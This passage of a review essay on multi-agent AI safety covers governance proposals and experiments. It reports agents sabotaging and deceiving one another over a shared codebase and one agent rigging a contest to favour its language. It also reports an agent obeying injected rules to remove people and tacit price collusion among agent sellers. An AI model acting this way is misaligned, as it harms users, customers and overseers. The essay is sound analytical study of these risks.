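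The hypothesis assumes that single agents' abilities will stay uneven long enough for a patchwork to form. If one model becomes good at nearly everything first, there will be no patchwork to detect. Tomašev and colleagues point out that their measures would still help govern how several such models interact.

They propose four layers of defence:

- Market design: agents trade inside a controlled environment with monitored links to the outside world. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner, and must deposit a bond before taking on high-risk work. Automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop trading when activity rises dangerously fast.
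- Baseline safety: each agent must meet standards for alignment, resistance to attack and reliable shutdown before it may enter.
- Monitoring: people and automated systems look for collusion, concentrations of power and sudden jumps in ability. The thresholds stay secret and change, since agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them.
- Regulation: laws assign liability for collective harm, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and authorities limit how much computing power any group can accumulate.

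The market rules include charges like the one on the variable search service. If one agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues would charge a high fee for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and a low fee for one that is new and verifiable. Unlike a contract that rewards an agent for serving its principal, this fee depends on how the agent affects others. It is harder to set than a charge for delay, because duplicates are sometimes useful and someone has to estimate what each piece of information is worth.

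Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one measure to be enough, but say that layered measures provide robust protection if their failures are largely unrelated, which is a demanding condition. Suppose three checks each miss one harmful transaction in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful transaction in a thousand gets past all three, but if the checks use the same model and miss the same cases, one in ten does. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* adds that this kind of failure is hard to spot, because a human supervisor who sees several confident agents agree takes it as confirmation.

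Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless buyers will pay extra for a certificate. The controlled environment is only worth using if agents inside it can affect the outside world, and every connection that allows this is a possible route for harm. Whoever runs the central registry and the circuit breakers could misuse them, or an emerging patchwork could take them over. Tomašev and colleagues raise all these problems themselves and describe many of the measures as undeveloped.

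### Composition as a route to safety

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, recommend building capable systems out of limited agents. They use "bounded" to cover limits on tools, permissions, computation and information. A general model that plans well may also be good at manipulation, and it is hard to remove one ability without damaging the other. A system of specialists could separate the abilities that cause harm in combination. For example, one agent could propose a payment and another, with different information, could approve it.

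A developer who wants to restrict an agent must know which resource its ability depends on. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs, one that looks up positions in a stored table and one that searches ahead. Extra thinking time improves the program that searches but not the one that uses the table, which would need more memory to improve.

The main safety benefit is that each component has a narrow job that someone can check. A contract can state what an agent may receive, return, read and spend, and logs of the messages between agents can help people trace a failure to its source. Hyland and colleagues warn against giving one agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication at once, because instructions on a malicious page could then lead it to send the data out.

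Separating those permissions isn't enough if the agents can exchange any text they like. Suppose one agent can read the user's card number and another can read product listings and write to sellers. A malicious listing could still cause the card number to leak, even though neither agent has all three permissions. The channel between them also needs to be restricted, for example to a form that accepts only a laptop's model and price. Hyland and colleagues do ask for interfaces of this kind, so the example is an objection only to a version of their proposal that leaves them out.

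Hyland's group and Tomašev's both expect networks to do things that no member can, and both think a network may be easier to govern than the inside of a large model, because people can observe and regulate messages between agents. Tomašev and colleagues worry mostly about networks that nobody designed, whereas Hyland and colleagues describe ones in which somebody has chosen every component and interface. Hyland and colleagues accept that most AI ecosystems are not developing this way.

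They also accept that a group of limited agents can be harder to predict than one model. The agent that assigns the tasks could also need so much information and authority that it becomes the kind of general system the design was meant to avoid. They suggest restricting its role, using several such agents that check one another, and referring critical decisions to people. Some tasks, including open-ended research, may also be hard to divide. How often the benefits outweigh these problems is an empirical question, which they argue should be studied, but they don't propose a test.

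### When is a group of AI agents a society?

In experiments, groups of AI agents have formed conventions and divided up markets. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers should study such groups in their own right, rather than as collections of separate agents or stand-ins for human society. They propose four conditions a group must meet to count as a society.

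| Condition | What it requires | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Individualised objectives | Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against those of other agents or the platform | A planner, a coder and a reviewer that exist only to produce one program |
| Rules and governance | A shared system determines what agents may do and see, settles disputes and punishes violations | Agents that meet on the open internet with no common rules |
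| Autonomy | Agents make their own decisions, though people may give them goals | Trading programs that carry out a firm's fixed strategy |
| Scale and complexity | Many agents influence one another over time and produce patterns that can't be reduced to individual behaviour | Two agents haggling, or chatbots that serve billions of people but never affect each other |

Objectives can be individual without being different. A market full of agents that each want to maximise their own profit meets that condition.

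Lee and colleagues think no existing system fully meets all four. One social simulation had 10,000 agents, but they shared cooperative goals under rules the designers had fixed. Market experiments give agents competing goals, but often involve just two agents and a rigid procedure. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has many agents and open-ended interaction, but we can't tell from its public posts how much the agents decide for themselves or what their users have told them to pursue.

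These conditions are a poor guide to when a network needs attention. Assistants that follow the single rule "use the quicker service" have too little autonomy to form a society under this definition, yet they still waste a quarter of a second per request. The conditions are more useful for judging how far an experiment's results apply elsewhere. For instance, an experiment in which two agents collude in a fixed game does not show whether a thousand would collude on a platform that punishes it. Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn each condition into settings they can vary, such as the actions open to an agent or how often the platform audits it. They warn that the settings interact, since very strict rules leave agents little room for autonomy.

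### What can a test of one agent certify?

Some properties of an agent hold in any network. A payment program that rejects every request above £600, whatever messages it receives, will still do so among a million other agents. Such a property can also limit what a group does. If ten of these programs are each allowed only one payment, they can't spend more than £6,000 in total, as long as nobody can start an eleventh.

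Testers can't try every message on a language model, so they usually only measure things like how often it completed a task or broke a rule in the situations they chose. Success at a task shows that an agent has the ability to do it, but the agent's network may also be able to do tasks the agent fails, because the agent may be able to hire another that succeeds.

Testing one agent can't show what happens when many others adopt the same policy. Suppose users split their requests evenly between the two search services, and an operator then introduces an assistant that always picks the quicker one. Users without the assistant keep splitting their requests evenly.

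| Share of requests handled by the assistant | Delay for its users (seconds) | Average delay for others | Average delay for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

In a trial on 1 per cent of requests, the assistant cuts its users' delay by about a third and causes no noticeable harm. Once it handles more than half of all requests, its users wait longer than they did before it existed. An operator who compared users with non-users would miss this, because users are better off than non-users for as long as any non-users remain.

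To detect the problem, an evaluator has to compare whole networks. They could introduce the assistant at different rates in separate regions and measure the average delay for everybody in each region. They would also have to give other agents time to adapt, and use the mix of models and the rules that the real network will have. Lee and colleagues give the example of a turn-taking procedure that works well for a few agents but breaks down among many, because they learn to flood the channel to get in first.

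Even then, the result applies only to networks like the one tested. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to renew their safety certificates periodically as tests improve. The search example suggests that an agent should also be retested when its market share grows, even if nobody has changed the agent.

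## How have AI agents behaved when they met other agents?

In the office tasks and the credit experiments, the AI models never met another agent that made its own choices. Other researchers have put agents together in shared codebases, chat servers, naming games and markets. Their results are relevant to several assumptions of the formal models, including the Nash equilibrium assumption that players have correct beliefs about one another.

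### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when agents had incompatible instructions. Three agents running the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested, all of which were from 2026.

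With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Each agent was only following its instructions. The mistake matters because an agent that merely wants a different language may agree to let a human decide, but has no reason to accept a truce if it wants to obstruct. In a structural causal game, this would be an error about the other players' utilities, and it could lead even an agent that reasoned perfectly to choose badly.

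Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes (about 118 of 120), whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

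The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes, one of its agents first won by locking the others out, then reversed this, so the conflict still ended in a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

When agents did make peace, they often apologised in notes left in the codebase, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One agent running Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden background program. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

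A model that gives each agent a fixed utility function would not predict this outcome, because the losing agents' goals changed during the episode. The outcome is also a problem for the three users, because the agents settled their disagreement by a procedure that none of the users had approved. A user who needed the program in another language for a reason other than speed would have lost without being asked.

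### Sharing out the work

Agents did better when the work was easy to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, which are small pieces of text. Agents that searched assigned parts of the code without communicating with each other found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens.

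The connected agents found about three times as many flaws per token. But the separate agents had to search in the core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the connected agents found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The connected agents' freedom to choose where to look may therefore explain more of their advantage than cooperation does. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so an operator could find more flaws by using both methods.

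Cooperation was harder when one agent's work depended on another's. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game, while Anthropic measured how many of their proposed changes reached the main program and how much they worked on the same files. In the largest groups, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but few were accepted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem, largely by each keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared files and still had a high proportion of their changes accepted. The games were bad whichever model the agents used.

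Some groups' prompts assigned roles, and others made a single agent the chief executive. Neither kind of prompt made much difference, so a modeller can't assume that a group has the structure its prompt describes.

Another of Anthropic's tests compares a group with a single agent. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent had showed that the other option was better. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often a majority voted for the better option.

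| Who decided | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |
| Four Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Four agents running one of the other models | 17–36%, depending on the model |

A group that tossed a coin would have been right half the time. So modelling most of these groups as one agent that knows everything its members know would be a serious mistake, even though nothing in the task set the members against each other. The laptop firm missed its recall because two goals conflicted, but here the agents failed to pass on or act on what they knew.

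Making agents trust each other more would help in the group task but hurt in others. In a separate test, one agent made decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The agent in this test needed to distrust the scout that disagreed with the rest, whereas in the group task a dissenting agent could have the decisive fact.

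### Copies that make the same choice

Agents running the same model often act alike even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their working copy of the code the same name. In another, agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. As with the two search services, a choice that might work for one agent failed when all of them made it.

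In theory, functional similarity (behaving alike) can help copies of a model cooperate. But when Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut their total reward. Similar behaviour isn't enough for cooperation, because the agents must also take their similarity into account when they choose. An experimenter could test this by telling only some groups that all the players run the same model.

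Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run Claude.

### Two weeks on a chat server

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents that had histories of their own. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6, both models from early 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server, and memory files it could edit. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them go wrong.

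The study documents eleven cases in which something noteworthy happened and five in which the researchers' attempts failed. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. For example, one agent gave a list of 124 emails to somebody who wasn't its owner, which shows that agents can leak information but not how often they do.

Two of the cases concern the boundary between an agent and its environment. In one, an agent called Flux was comparing notes with another agent when it mistook its own earlier messages in the chat for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. An agent in the standard model can't make this mistake, because the model separates its actions from its percepts.

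In the other case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. A stranger could rewrite part of Ash's policy by editing a web page, which can't happen to AIXI. Anyone predicting Ash's behaviour from its model and memory file alone would have missed the effect of these edits.

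The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, had the same model and owner, but when a researcher asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later read each other's summaries of the day, and Doug warned Mira that the researcher had made the same request of both. Mira then decided to be more careful, so contact between the agents brought their policies closer together.

Contact with other agents can also make an agent too confident. Somebody emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they relied on that same chat account to check it. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation. If the account really had been stolen, both checks would have failed.

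In *Agents of Chaos*, people started most of what the agents did, and the agents rarely used their ability to schedule their own work. The study is therefore better evidence of how people can influence a network of agents than of what such a network does when left alone.

### A bias that appears only in a group

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a much simpler setting, which let them repeat the experiment many times. In each round, two agents chosen at random pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger group. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all from 2023 and 2024 and much older than those in the other studies.

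In 20 to 40 runs per model, each population of 24 agents settled on one of ten names. The names were single letters and equally good, but some won far more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference in the first round.

A simpler version with Llama 3.1 and two names, Q and M, shows how the bias arises. Agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no bias. By the third round, agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. The increase comes from how the model responds to failure. Agents that had tried Q and then M, failing both times, went back to Q in 45 per cent of cases, while those that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85 per cent. As more agents chose M, it succeeded more often, which led still more agents to choose it.

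The result shows that testing agents one at a time can miss problems, since an evaluator who asked an agent with no memory of earlier rounds to choose a name would find nothing wrong. In principle, the evaluator could test a single agent with every possible memory. A full memory of five rounds can take $4^5 = 1{,}024$ forms with two names, which is manageable, but $100^5$, or ten billion, with ten names.

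Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival name, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. The share needed depended on both the name and the model, and ranged from 2 per cent of the population (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Lee and colleagues accept that the agents were autonomous, but don't consider the experiment a real society because the agents were nearly all alike and had so few choices.

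### High prices without an agreement

Anthropic studied groups of three to eight Claude agents selling the same product. Agents that could communicate privately agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without a private channel matched each other's publicly listed prices to the penny, which is close to tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices high without ever agreeing to do so.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) ran a larger experiment with the cheapest model from each of four companies as of September 2026: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, all at their lowest reasoning setting. Four sellers set prices simultaneously in each of 200 periods. They could see one another's past prices but couldn't communicate. Lee prompted them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations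 20 times.

In a single period, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.33, and a cartel would charge 2.05. If $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit over the last 50 periods, $\pi^N$ the profit at the Nash price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the cartel price, the collusion index is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

An index of 0 means that sellers earn no more than at the Nash price, and 1 means that they earn as much as a cartel.

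| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers look competitive on the index, but their prices had drifted so high that customers stopped buying. The mixed markets show that averaging results from uniform markets can mislead, although none of the seven mixtures differed significantly from that average on Lee's main test after correction for multiple tests.

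High prices can be part of an equilibrium when sellers meet repeatedly, if they punish anyone who undercuts. Here, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Yet after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers followed a new undercut with a price cut of their own only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent. Such a weak threat seems unlikely to have deterred rivals from undercutting. A simpler explanation for the high prices is that both models started high, lowered their prices for a while and then mostly stopped changing them.

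The failures support this explanation. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned about 0.03 per period. Any of them could have earned about 0.46 in the next period by cutting its price to 2.05, according to the game's demand formula. But the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) warns that high profits alone don't establish tacit collusion, and these runs show that agents' talk of cooperation doesn't establish it either.

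Customers pay the same price whether sellers collude strategically or hardly respond to undercutting, but a remedy may work in only one of these cases. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which collusion is harder to sustain when one seller has worse market data, because that seller can't reliably detect undercutting and so can't credibly threaten to punish it. Restricting data might therefore break up a strategic cartel, but would probably have little effect on unresponsive sellers.

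### Strategy, role-play or poor coordination?

Most of these settings are artificial, and small changes to them could change the results. The evidence on prompts is mixed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites earlier research in which language models colluded under a variety of prompts, while Lee cites research in which harmless-looking changes in wording altered how much they colluded. Both findings can be right if wording affects the amount of collusion more than whether it occurs. Lee used only one prompt, so the four models may rank differently under another.

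Agents have also worked together outside experiments on cooperation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the incident.

Anthropic studied only its own models and chose which results to publish. Many of them are unflattering, but the finding that newer models make peace more often favours the company. Researchers outside Anthropic could check that finding by repeating the codebase experiment with other developers' models, and with three different models in the same episode.

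Role-play is hard to rule out. A model may have read many stories about rival programs and may behave as it expects a character in one to behave. In the naming game, the prompt asked the model to predict a player's next move. Whether a model pursues a goal or imitates someone who does may not matter for forecasting its behaviour in the same setting. The difference matters when the setting changes, because an imitator may respond to details of the story that are irrelevant to the goal.

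Poor coordination explains the abandoned changes to the fantasy game and the prices stuck at 3.00 better than strategy does, since the agents gained nothing from either. It doesn't fully explain the codebase conflict. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they would disguise their programs to hide them from the others, which is strategic even if a misunderstanding started the fight. An experimenter could test how much the misunderstanding contributed by telling all three agents the others' instructions at the start. If the sabotage stopped, the agents' false beliefs about one another would be the main cause. If it continued, the cause would more likely be the incompatible instructions, and better communication wouldn't be enough to prevent it.
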